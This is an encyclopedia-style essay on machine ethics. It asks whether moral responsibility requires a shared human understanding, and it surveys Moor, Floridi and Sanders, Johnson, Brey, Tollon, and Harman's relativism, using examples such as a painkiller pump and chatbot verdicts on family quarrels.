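# Machine ethics: does moral responsibility require a shared human understanding of the world?

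## The question and its terms

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how artificial systems can make moral decisions, and by what standards. Philosophers and computer scientists founded the field around the turn of this century, and responsibility is one of its open questions. Human beings who hold one another to moral standards largely share a background. They want and fear similar things, use words like "cruel" and "fair" in much the same way, and grew up making and breaking promises. An artificial system may have none of this background, and its moral opinions, if it has any, may change from one conversation to the next. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can be responsible for anything and whether ethical standards apply to it at all.

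The question has become practical because people now ask chatbots to judge their conduct. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister over the care of their mother and asks a chatbot whether he is at fault. The chatbot says he is not. He then tells the same events as a story about somebody else, and the chatbot blames the brother. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the narrator's point of view but not the facts altered 24.3% of the verdicts of four models that newer ones have since replaced.

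A friend who gave both answers would owe the man an explanation. He could ask her which one she believed, and he might come to think less of her judgment or candour. He can ask the chatbot the same question and will get a fluent reply, but it is unclear whether that reply reports a belief. He could also bypass the chatbot and complain to the company that sells it. Each of these reactions assumes something different about what he is dealing with, and the terms below distinguish these assumptions.

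### Where machine ethics came from

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began the research programme in machine ethics and presented a paper, "Towards Machine Ethics", with Chris Armen in 2004. Most people then thought the idea was science fiction, as the Andersons and colleagues recall in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), a published conversation. The Andersons wanted to show that quite simple autonomous systems already behave in ways that matter morally, that a computer can represent ethics and calculate with it, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. In *Machine Ethics*, a volume they edited, they distinguish the field from ethics for people who use machines. A code of conduct for users leaves the moral decision with a person, whereas machine ethics tries to give the machine a procedure for making that decision itself.

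Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, gave the engineering case for building ethical decision-making into machines. Their example was the driverless train, already in service in several cities. Hundreds of engineers on different teams build such a machine, and sometimes no single person can grasp how the whole will respond to a new situation. If the designers cannot foresee every case, the system must be able to assess its options. Allen and colleagues deliberately put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asked only how to make it act as if it were a moral agent. That was a sensible way to get work started, but it left the question of responsibility open.

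Researchers have tried two main methods, which Wallach calls top-down and bottom-up in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*. In the top-down method, designers choose a rule or a theory and program the machine to apply it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of MoralDM, a program that weighs costs and benefits until a "sacred value" is at stake and then gives less weight to consequences. In the bottom-up method, the machine learns from cases. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on moral dilemmas and their accepted answers, then tested it on new ones, but concluded that learning from cases was not enough. The Andersons combined the methods. They took cases on which ethicists agree, such as whether a doctor should press a patient who refuses treatment, and had a program use them to derive a principle for settling conflicts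 between duties.

Wallach saw problems with both. Even following the instruction to produce the greatest good requires extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and the learning programs of 2009 fell far short of what a small child can do. Language models have changed the second part of that assessment, because they learn from examples on a scale that nobody in the field was then planning for. The Andersons did not welcome this development. Michael Anderson objected in 2021 that such systems are black boxes built from unvetted data, so it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that they will behave ethically.

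### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives an influential classification of ethical agents. An ethical impact agent has moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant features of many different situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to look to fiction and the future for examples, and suggested a robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane. A full ethical agent can also make such judgments, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) as well. The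 standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation, and the Andersons adopted that aim. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, replies that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. This seems right for the watch, since calling it an agent adds nothing to saying that it has effects. The scheme is still in use, however, and Czyszczoń (2025) asked how well it serves regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

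A language model fits the scheme awkwardly. It can respond to almost any moral situation a person can describe, which is more than Moor hoped for from an explicit agent. But an explicit agent acts from ethical considerations, not just in line with them, and philosophers dispute whether a language model does so. Moor thought the most serious objection to machine ethics was that computers lack common sense. That objection has lost much of its force now that programs respond sensibly to ordinary accounts of family quarrels. His worry about empathy has lost less. A robot that feels nothing may overlook what people need, so Moor proposed giving it a theory of human needs and the outward signs that reveal them, which it could use to infer those needs.

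### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage of text, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The numbers start out close to random, so the first predictions are useless. Developers run the program over an enormous collection of text, compare each prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjust the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. A second stage of training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers or rate competing ones, and some developers also write principles of conduct and have a model grade answers against them. Developers then adjust the numbers further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

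The trained model has learned from a vast record of human life, including confessions, court reports, novels, letters of condolence and arguments about who should have apologised. It has also absorbed the record's faults. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* points out that models may inherit offensive and stereotyped material from their sources. Training does not give the model the life that the record describes. Nobody brought it up, and it has no body to injure. It has never lost a friend through its own fault or been refused forgiveness. Many recent models also learn from images and sound, or by carrying out tasks on a computer, but they still have had no childhood or family.

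This history makes a model's remarks about itself poor evidence of whether it has moral views. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that ChatGPT and Sonnet sometimes declined to answer ethical dilemmas, saying that as an AI they had no personal feelings or moral preferences. The researchers then told them to pick an option anyway. A developer can use the second stage of training to make such disclaimers frequent or rare, and could just as easily use it to produce professions of deep moral conviction.

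### Three questions that people run together

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines that someone or something called Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Tommy might be a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Marvin's loss is the same in each case, but what we can sensibly say about Tommy varies considerably. If Tommy is an artificial system, there are three questions to ask.

Can people hold a machine to moral standards? To hold something to a standard here means to judge its conduct acceptable or unacceptable and to act on that judgment. It involves no claim that anyone deserves blame. A hospital that stops using a triage program because the program neglects the poor has held it to a standard. Allen and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm to a toaster that catches fire. The system may be as blameless as the toaster,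 but that does not protect the people it might hurt. Allen and colleagues want such a system to be able to recognise possible harm and choose accordingly.

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. Most writers add that a moral agent can be responsible for its actions. Some, including Semler, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, distinguish beings whose acts can be wrong from beings who can be responsible for them. Floridi and Sanders define moral agency by behaviour alone. One reason to draw the distinction is that many parents would call it wrong for a three-year-old to bite her brother, but few would blame her as they would an adult. A moral agent also differs from a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. Whether people can wrong a machine does not depend on whether the machine can do wrong.

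The second question is whether the machine is morally responsible, meaning a fitting target of praise or blame for what it does. If it is not, the first question, whether moral standards apply to what it does, remains open. Someone who argues that moral standards don't apply to a chatbot's advice because it is only a machine confuses the two questions. So does someone who shows that the advice was bad and concludes that the chatbot deserves blame for it.

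### Three kinds of responsibility

Philosophers, drawing largely on Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, distinguish three kinds of responsibility: attributability, answerability and accountability. Suppose a colleague repeats at dinner something you told her in confidence. Her act is attributable to her if it expresses her character, such as a streak of disloyalty, but not if someone had drugged her. She is answerable for it if you can properly ask what she took to be a reason for speaking, and expect her to defend that reason or give it up. She is accountable for it if you may blame or sanction her, for example by resenting what she did, demanding an apology, or penalizing her by no longer confiding in her.

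The three senses of responsibility apply differently to the chatbot that judged the quarrel twice. Attributability looks doubtful if changing the narrator is enough to change the verdict, because it is then hard to identify a settled character that either verdict expresses. Answerability has some support, since the chatbot will give reasons on request, but it may give them equally well for both verdicts, and a justification composed afterwards need not be what led to the verdict. For accountability, Moor suggests treating robots that fall short of full agency as the cause of the harm, then repairing or reprogramming them. Repair may work very well as a remedy, but it has little in common with blame, which the colleague is supposed to understand and which may leave her ashamed.

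### The argument and its ambiguous premise

The case against responsible machines often rests on the thought that they do not understand the human world. Different writers press different parts of it. Put together, the parts make this argument:

1. Only a being that can understand and respond to moral demands is morally responsible.
2. Understanding and responding to moral demands takes a shared human understanding of the world.
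3. Artificial systems lack that shared understanding.
4. So artificial systems are not morally responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "shared understanding" means the same thing throughout. The first premise is most plausible for accountability, because there seems little point in blaming something that cannot understand blame. It is less obvious for attributability, since a man may be thoroughly cruel and yet unresponsive to every moral demand. The third premise could concern only existing systems or every system that anyone could build, and the broader claim needs much more defence. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which has support in how people actually reason. Wallach observes that everyday moral reasoning draws on a vast store of knowledge and experience, including emotions, conscience and a sense of what it is to act among other people. These are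 different kinds of things, though, and "shared understanding" can mean at least four of them.

Shared understanding can mean shared concerns, or caring about the same things. Someone who dreads pain does not need to learn why torture is serious. It can mean shared concepts, or the ability to sort cases as other people do, such as telling a cruel joke from an affectionate one. Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. Shared understanding can mean shared experience, as when a widow knows what a new widower is going through because she has lost a spouse too. It can also mean shared practices, such as promising, thanking and apologising. A child learns what a promise is partly by breaking one and facing the friend who relied on it.

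A being can have some of these without the others. An immigrant in her first week has ordinary human concerns and plenty of experience, but may not know how people in her new country apologise. A language model is in roughly the opposite position. It can explain the etiquette of apology in dozens of countries and usually applies "cruel" where a competent speaker would, but there is no good evidence that it has ever felt sorry.

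The argument therefore changes with the meaning of "shared understanding". If it means shared concepts, the third premise is in doubt for the best current systems. If it means shared experience, the third premise is hard to deny, but defending the second then requires showing that a being must have felt grief or shame itself to grasp its moral obligations. Moor's robot, which infers what it cannot feel, directly challenges that claim. If it means shared concerns, the question is whether a being that cares about none of the things people care about can have moral obligations at all. If it means shared practices, much depends on what counts as taking part, since millions of people now argue with chatbots every day, reproach them and receive apologies.

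## Moral agency defined by behaviour alone

If something can be a moral agent without understanding anything, none of the four kinds of shared understanding matters for moral agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then his colleague at Oxford, argue that this is possible. They observed that environmental philosophers had greatly enlarged the class of things that people can wrong, but few had reconsidered which things can do wrong. They proposed a "mindless morality", in which an agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. Machines, animals and companies could then all be moral agents.

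### Choosing what to observe

People describe the same thing differently depending on what they want to know about it. Suppose you overhear three people discussing an object you cannot see. Anne, who might buy it, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who repairs things as a hobby, says the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, complains about fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car, and none of them is mistaken. Each is using a different level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for a chosen set of observables. An observable is a feature of the thing, together with the values that feature can take.

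Floridi and Sanders think that arguments about what counts as an agent make no progress because people do not say which observables they have in mind. Alan Turing avoided a similar dispute about intelligence by fixing a setting, a typed conversation, and asking what a machine would have to do in it to pass for a person.

Floridi and Sanders argue in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) that people can compare levels of abstraction and prefer one to another, for example because it is more informative or explains more. This is their response to the worry about relativism, that anything could be an agent if someone picked a convenient level. A nurse who observed only the colour of a hospital device would learn nothing she needed to know. People can therefore criticise a choice of level, but only by appealing to some purpose.

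### Three conditions for being an agent

An agent, at a given level, is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without directly responding to something outside it, so it must have at least two states. It is adaptable if its interactions can change its rules for moving between states, so that an observer sees it learning from experience. These requirements are modest. In ethics, autonomy usually means governing oneself by reasons, but even a timer could be autonomous in the sense used here.

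Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can do something that causes moral good or evil. They illustrate this with two hospital attendants, H and W, whom we observe only through a security camera and records of what they do. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills a patient and W cures another. One attendant is a human and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that if you cannot tell which is which, you should agree that both are moral agents.

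That inference is too quick. If a silent film does not show whether a driver hit a pedestrian on purpose, we look for better evidence rather than conclude that murder and accident are the same. Likewise, a description of behaviour alone may leave out the difference between H and W that matters. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critical study of the proposal, makes the related point that Floridi and Sanders treat moral agents as essentially systems viewed at one particular level. Their definition therefore works only if that level includes what is relevant to morality. A doctor could describe a patient's immune system as interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and it can kill the patient by attacking her organs, but few people would call it a moral agent.

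### An illustration with a drug pump

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller once an hour after an operation. The patient enters a pain score from 0 to 10, and the pump multiplies it by a stored number to get the dose in milligrams. The stored number starts at 0.5. Whenever the score has not fallen since the previous hour, the program adds 0.25 to the stored number, up to a maximum of 1. The nurses can see the scores and the doses but not the stored number.

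| Hour | Pain score | Stored number | Dose (mg) | Total for the last three hours (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

At the nurses' level, the pump is an agent. It is interactive because the patient's score affects the pump and the drug affects the patient. It is autonomous because it switches itself from waiting to dosing each hour. It is also adaptable, as far as the nurses can tell, because a score of 4 brings 2 mg in the first hour, 3 mg in the second and 4 mg in the third. Because the drug can relieve the patient or kill her, the pump is a moral agent.

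The engineer who wrote the program can also see the stored number. To her, the rule never changes, and the apparent learning is a routine update. The pump and its doses are the same, but at her level the pump is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders make this point with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stood for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside it stood for possible moves. A bead drawn at random from the box determined each of Menace's moves. After a loss, Michie's procedure removed a bead for each move Menace had made. After a draw it doubled those beads, and after a win it quadrupled them, until Menace no longer lost. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees Menace adapt, which a single game doesn't show, and at that level Menace is an agent. Someone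 who can also look into the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

Whether a language model meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions also depends on who is asking, and why. A woman who tells a chatbot that she prefers blunt answers will usually get blunter ones for the rest of the conversation, so from her side it adapts. But the billions of numbers inside the model normally stay the same while she talks to it. An engineer who observes those numbers and the whole conversation sees a fixed procedure running on a lengthening text.

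### Who sets the threshold

Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold on the observables, and evil if any action violates it. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns another value, such as a number. People agree in advance on the highest value they will accept, called the tolerance. Suppose the hospital allows no more than 10 mg in any three hours. The threshold function is then the three-hour total, and the tolerance is 10 mg. The total reaches 12 mg in the fifth hour, so the pump is evil by this definition, even though its totals in the other five hours are acceptable.

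"Evil" is an odd word for a pump, but a larger problem is that the verdict depends so heavily on what the hospital chose to measure. If the limit were 5 mg in any single hour, the same six doses would make the pump good. A broken pump that gave nothing would pass either test, even with the patient in agony. Floridi and Sanders's futuristic hospital thermostat avoids that mistake. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, so neglect counts against it too. Someone still has to decide what well-being is desirable and how large a shortfall is acceptable.

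Floridi and Sanders accept that human beings must use ethical judgment to set the tolerance. They don't require perfection, so an email filter might count as good if it misdirects no more than an agreed percentage of messages. For human conduct, they think thresholds are only partly quantifiable and usually rest on some form of consensus. Their proposal therefore still depends on some shared understanding. Although the pump itself needs none, the people who set its limit must know that pain is bad and that a fatal overdose is worse.

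A threshold can be useful even without a complete formula for right and wrong. A company could require that no more than 5% of its chatbot's verdicts on quarrels change when the narrator changes. It could apply this test without first deciding whether the chatbot had moral beliefs. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested would fail by a wide margin. Passing would not show that the verdicts were right, since a chatbot could pass by consistently blaming the wrong person.

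### Causing evil without deserving blame

Most people who resist the proposal will say that a machine lacks something essential to moral agency. Floridi and Sanders consider four candidates: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. Goals are easy to add to the list of observables, and many programs already behave as if they had them. Intentional states, such as wanting and meaning to do something, cannot be observed directly even in other people, so Floridi and Sanders set them aside when deciding who is a moral agent. They answer the objection about freedom by claiming that an adaptable system could have acted differently had it chosen differently. This reply is weak because the objector doubts that the system chooses anything.

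In response to the objection about responsibility, Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. But they deny that the agent therefore falls outside morality. That conclusion assumes that every moral assessment is about who deserves praise or blame, which they call a juridical fallacy. Parents correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do. A search-and-rescue dog does good when it finds a missing person, even though the dog is playing a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother. Floridi and Sanders regard him as the source of both evils but not as responsible for them.

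They call an agent accountable for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source, and responsible only if the agent also has the right intentional states. Their "accountability" is therefore much weaker than the kind that makes resentment and demands for an apology fitting. The pump is accountable for the overdose by their definition, but it does not follow that anyone may resent it.

The three examples do not support the distinction equally well. Oedipus blinds himself when he learns what he has done, and only someone who understands such acts could respond that way. Parents correct a toddler partly so that she will become responsible. Both examples show that a being may cause evil without being to blame, but both concern humans who can understand blame or will learn to. The dog is a better comparison for a machine, but it is unclear what calling it a moral agent adds to saying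 that it saved someone's life.

Floridi and Sanders recommend three grades of censure instead of blame. People can monitor and modify a harmful system, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar choices when it finds an infected file. Floridi and Sanders compare these measures with the censure, isolation and execution of human offenders, but they do not regard them as punishment and liken them to raising the banks of a river that floods.

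They also went through a 1992 code of ethics from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and thought that all but one of its sixteen rules made sense for artificial agents. The doubtful one was the rule to improve public understanding. Similarly, one chess rating system can measure the play of both people and programs. If the hospital corrects the pump's program and the three-hour total stays below 10 mg, the censure has worked, but it would have worked equally well on a pump that nobody called an agent.

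### What designers and users contribute

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), objects to levels of abstraction that leave people out. She begins with the traditional account of action, which has five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; the agent's body does something; the mental states cause what the body does; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect can help or harm someone. Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first. John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both may have a gun within reach, yet only John forms the intention to shoot. Johnson attributes this difference to freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

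Some programs are unpredictable too, and a defender of machine agency might call that freedom. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That argument doesn't support her claim that computers can never be independent moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that the two are alike.

Johnson's positive view is more persuasive, and it does not depend on that claim. Suppose a landmine kills a child many years after a war. Nobody intended this death or was operating the mine, but the mine differs morally from a falling rock because a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it. In Johnson's terms the mine has intentionality, meaning that people have set it up to do one thing when another happens. She calls such artifacts moral entities. They belong to the moral world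 because of what people have built into them, but they are not moral agents.

Johnson extends this account to programs that learn. Her example is a program that breaks into computers across the internet, plants a worm and works out better methods as it goes. Eventually, its designer and user may not know exactly what it does. Johnson concludes that they took a risk and are still involved. In her view, designer, artifact and user act together, and moral evaluation should cover all three. In the case of the pump, that would include the engineer who left out a three-hour check and the hospital that bought the pump without one.

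Johnson fears that talk of machine agency hides such people and makes technology seem to develop on its own. Floridi and Sanders worry about the opposite mistake of insisting on an individual culprit. Large teams write software, reuse components of uncertain origin and release programs that change in use, so there may be no single culprit. Both concerns are reasonable. A nurse should stop the pump before anyone knows whose fault the overdose was, and the hospital should then find out who could have prevented it. Calling the pump the source of the harm helps the nurse act, but the hospital could use it as an excuse not to investigate.

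Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the method of abstraction against Floridi and Sanders. They compare a user's view of a program with its designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the program does. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see a difference between the program and a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that even if a program can modify its whole table, learns, and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer retains strong moral responsibility.

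Floridi and Sanders could agree about the fixed table, since they say that Menace is not an agent to someone who can see inside the boxes. The disagreement is about whether the designer's view overrides the user's. Floridi and Sanders think that a level of abstraction that leaves out the code suits commercial software, because its users cannot read the code. Awkwardly, this means that a company could publish its code and turn an agent into a non-agent for everyone who read it, without changing what the program did.

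The designer's view also raises a problem for those who deny that machines can be moral agents. Suppose that scientists could one day describe a human being as completely as the engineer describes the pump. At that level of description, the person would no longer be adaptable and so would not be an agent. Floridi and Sanders do not claim that science will get that far. But anyone who thinks people would remain moral agents after such a discovery cannot exclude machines merely because an expert can see their rules. Someone who releases a program that can rewrite itself has still taken a risk with other people's safety, whether or not the program is an agent.

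### Moral roles without agency

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, asks what we gain and lose by extending the word "agent" to machines. In his view, a good concept draws attention to something important without obscuring something else. Under the standard concept, moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected by others to behave morally, and are responsible for what they do. Writers who call artifacts moral agents rightly notice that artifacts influence conduct. A speed bump and a police officer can both make drivers slow down. But a driver can argue with the officer, who may change her mind, whereas people can only redesign or remove the bump. Brey fears that using a single word for both will hide this difference.

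Brey proposes a separate branch of ethics, structural ethics, to study networks of people and things. Anything in a network that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral conduct is a moral factor. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving, while a pothole that happens to slow traffic is an accidental one. To assess the privacy of a camera system, one would examine the software, the operators' training, the rules they follow and who can enter the monitoring room. In the hospital overdose, the factors would include the pump, the missing check and the number of nurses on duty, but Brey would assign responsibility only to people.

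This gives us much of what Floridi and Sanders wanted. We can identify the harmful machine and justify changing it without implying that it resembles a person. Brey objects to their dropping responsibility from moral agency because philosophers have traditionally tied the two together, but that objection is not decisive against an openly new definition. His concern about lost distinctions is more serious, particularly now that people can argue with a chatbot and get it to change its answer. A changed answer does not show that the chatbot weighed the argument, though it may make the chatbot seem closer to the officer than to the speed bump. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agents" for advanced systems that can explain their moral decisions and accept corrections. They would resemble human agents in some ways but lack free will and the capacity to feel blame or praise.

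### The problem of other minds

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, denies that these inner capacities should decide the matter. Nobody can observe another person's experiences, so we judge that a friend is sorry from what she says and does. Tollon argues that requiring internal states for moral agency therefore runs into the problem of other minds, the puzzle of how we know that anyone else has a mind at all. He instead offers a functionalist account, which bases moral agency on what a system does rather than on what it is like inside. He goes further than Floridi and Sanders by claiming that a machine may one day be morally responsible when no human is, even if nobody could punish it.

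The argument rightly warns against demanding proof from machines that we never ask of each other. But moral agency could still require something that is hard to verify. Whether a witness is lying, for example, depends on what he believes, not on his tone and gestures, even though his beliefs are harder to observe. We also have evidence about other people beyond their behaviour. They have bodies and brains like ours, and they learned to say "sorry" in circumstances similar to ours. A language model learned to produce apologies from what such people wrote. Its apology is therefore weaker evidence of remorse than the same words from a friend, even if we are willing to judge both by what they do.

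Tollon could reply that this begs the question, because a functionalist does not require remorse in addition to the right pattern of behaviour. The pattern would then have to be much richer than Floridi and Sanders's three conditions, since Menace meets those at one level of abstraction and nobody thinks a set of matchboxes can be responsible. A functionalist would have to say which abilities responsibility requires, such as recognising a moral reason or keeping a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Whether it also requires felt experience is a further dispute.

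### Agency without intelligence

Floridi still did not credit machines with minds as they became more fluent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that ChatGPT and similar language models can process text with extraordinary success while lacking intelligence and understanding. On this view, engineers have built systems that can act successfully without the intelligence humans need to do so. Some of his evidence, such as failures in elementary logic and arithmetic, quickly became outdated. His central claim is harder to test, because he expects a successful agent to give fluent and correct answers even if it lacks intelligence.

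On Floridi's view, a chatbot could be a source of good and evil, and subject to correction, while understanding nothing about the people it advises. The argument from shared understanding may seem to rule this out. Floridi and Sanders are right about standards. The hospital can limit the pump's doses, check whether it stays within the limit and withdraw it if it does not, and none of this requires the pump to know what pain is. But Johnson and Brey could approve all of these steps and still refuse to call the pump a moral agent, so the case for standards does not depend on the new definition.

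The definition is less help in settling who or what can be responsible. Floridi and Sanders say that responsibility requires the right intentional states, which a system can lack even if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A critic can therefore accept the whole proposal and still hold that only a being with a shared human understanding can deserve blame. In practice, a machine's understanding also cannot always be treated as irrelevant. Designers can easily specify a limit of ten milligrams, but nobody can list in advance everything that would make advice to a grieving family cruel. To avoid cruelty in cases its designers did not foresee, a system must be able to tell which features of those cases matter.

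## Whether moral requirements bind beings with different concerns

A being could know which features of a situation matter to people without caring about any of them. It would know that a blow hurts and that the victim minds, but strike whenever that was convenient. If "shared understanding" means shared concerns, the argument that machines cannot be morally responsible depends on the claim that moral requirements do not apply to such a being. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended that claim with an example about visitors from space.

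### Harman's argument

Harman, in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish translation of a paper from 1975, supposes that intelligent beings land on Earth who care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to injure us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would naturally fight back. We would regard them as terrible enemies and might try to destroy them, but we would not accuse them of failing to do what they should. His argument runs as follows:

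1. If someone ought morally to do something, that person has a reason to do it.
2. A person's reasons come from his or her own goals, desires and intentions.
3. The visitors have no goals, desires or intentions that give them a reason to spare us.
4. So it is not true that they ought morally to spare us, and it is not wrong of them to attack.

The conclusion covers only what Harman calls inner judgments, which say that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. Calling someone evil, a traitor or an enemy is not an inner judgment. Harman's example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt, and he finds arguments against murder merely amusing. Harman thinks we misuse language if we say that this man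 ought not to kill Ortcutt, because we imply that our moral considerations matter to him. In Harman's view, we can still call him a criminal and send the police after him. We can also say that the killing was wrong, which evaluates the act, but not that it was wrong *of him*, which relates the act to his reasons.

Harman's point is easy to miss because "ought" has other uses, which his argument does not concern. Detectives waiting at the bank may say that the killer ought to arrive soon, meaning that they expect him. Someone considering the killer's plan may say that he ought to use the back door, meaning that this would be the sensible way in. Anyone can say that people ought not to commit murder, meaning that it is terrible that they do.

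Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four terms, Ought(A, D, C, M), meaning that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the act that A has the best reasons to perform. Different considerations can support different acts. You ought to go to the board meeting, considering that you promised, but you ought to go to the funeral, considering that you are the only surviving relative. The attitudes can vary too, as when someone says that as a Christian you ought to turn the other cheek, but that he himself proposes to hit back. Harman suggests that in moral judgments M consists of intentions to keep an agreement, usually unspoken, on the understanding that others intend to keep it too. An act can therefore be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another, just as a dog can be large for a chihuahua but not for dogs in general. Harman's visitors from outer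 space have no such agreement with us.

Harman finds the same oddity in saying that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, which sounds too weak to him. He finds it less odd to say the same of an imagined Stalin who dreaded killing millions but believed that the alternative was worse, so he does not attribute the oddity to the scale of the crime. That Stalin would at least have felt the force of the objection. But a remark can be too weak and still be true. For example, it is true but far too weak to say that burning down an occupied orphanage is inconsiderate.

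### A classroom test

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes a version of the case that he discusses with students. Martians land on Earth and prove invulnerable to all our weapons. They care nothing for human beings and have no reason to refrain from harming them. Ought the Martians to refrain anyway, and would it be wrong of them not to?

One student immediately says that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Another says that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain. When Harman reminds her that, by hypothesis, they have no reason at all to refrain, she withdraws the claim that they have a moral reason. He then asks whether harming people can be wrong of the Martians if they have no reason not to, and she withdraws the claim that it is wrong. A more stubborn student starts with the same answers, but when reminded of the hypothesis,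 he says he thought it ruled out only reasons of self-interest. He does not see how the Martians could lack a moral reason.

Harman takes the immediate "no" as strong evidence that a student is a moral relativist, and the stubborn answer as very strong evidence that a student is not. He is inclined to think that only a relativist could give way as the other student does. This seems doubtful, because a student may also give way to a professor's leading questions. Harman describes types of exchange but does not count how many students gave each answer, so the test does not show what most people think either.

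The stubborn student has noticed that the example stipulates both that the Martians do not care about us and that they have no reason to spare us. A relativist thinks that a being has no reason to spare us if doing so would serve nothing it cares about, but an opponent thinks that it could still have a reason. An example that stipulates both facts cannot settle which of them is right.

### Where reasons come from

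Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of the premise that reasons depend on an agent's own motives. In "Internal and External Reasons", published in 1979, he argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. These motives can include loyalties, projects and ideals as well as appetites. Deliberation can also correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle that he doesn't realise contains petrol. Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and sees nothing in it to regret. We can call this man selfish or brutal, but Williams denied that he has a reason to behave better if none of his motives could lead him to do so.

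Harman sets a similar limit in *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978). In his view, a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or would accept it if they knew the facts, thought things through and had no non-moral defect such as confusion. He could therefore criticise a visitor that shot at people because it mistook them for statues, or one whose own ideals, properly thought out, would protect human beings. His conclusion applies only to a being that would remain indifferent however much it knew and however well it reasoned, as he suspects some professional killers would.

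Immanuel Kant would have denied that such a being escapes morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that the moral law binds every rational being, so it cannot rest on what human beings happen to want, because other rational beings might want different things. His test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep cannot will this, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises. A being can follow that argument without feeling any affection for the lender. If the argument works at all, it applies to Martians too, since they can presumably reason well enough to follow it.

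Harming the weak is a harder case for Kant. A human has trouble willing that the strong may injure the weak, since he may be weak himself one day, but an invulnerable Martian has no such worry. Kant also argued that each rational being regards its own existence as an end and not merely as a means, on a ground that holds equally for every other rational being, so consistency requires it to treat the others as ends too. A critic can reply that even if each of us matters to himself, it takes a further argument to show that you must matter to me. Philosophers still disagree about whether Kantians have such an argument.

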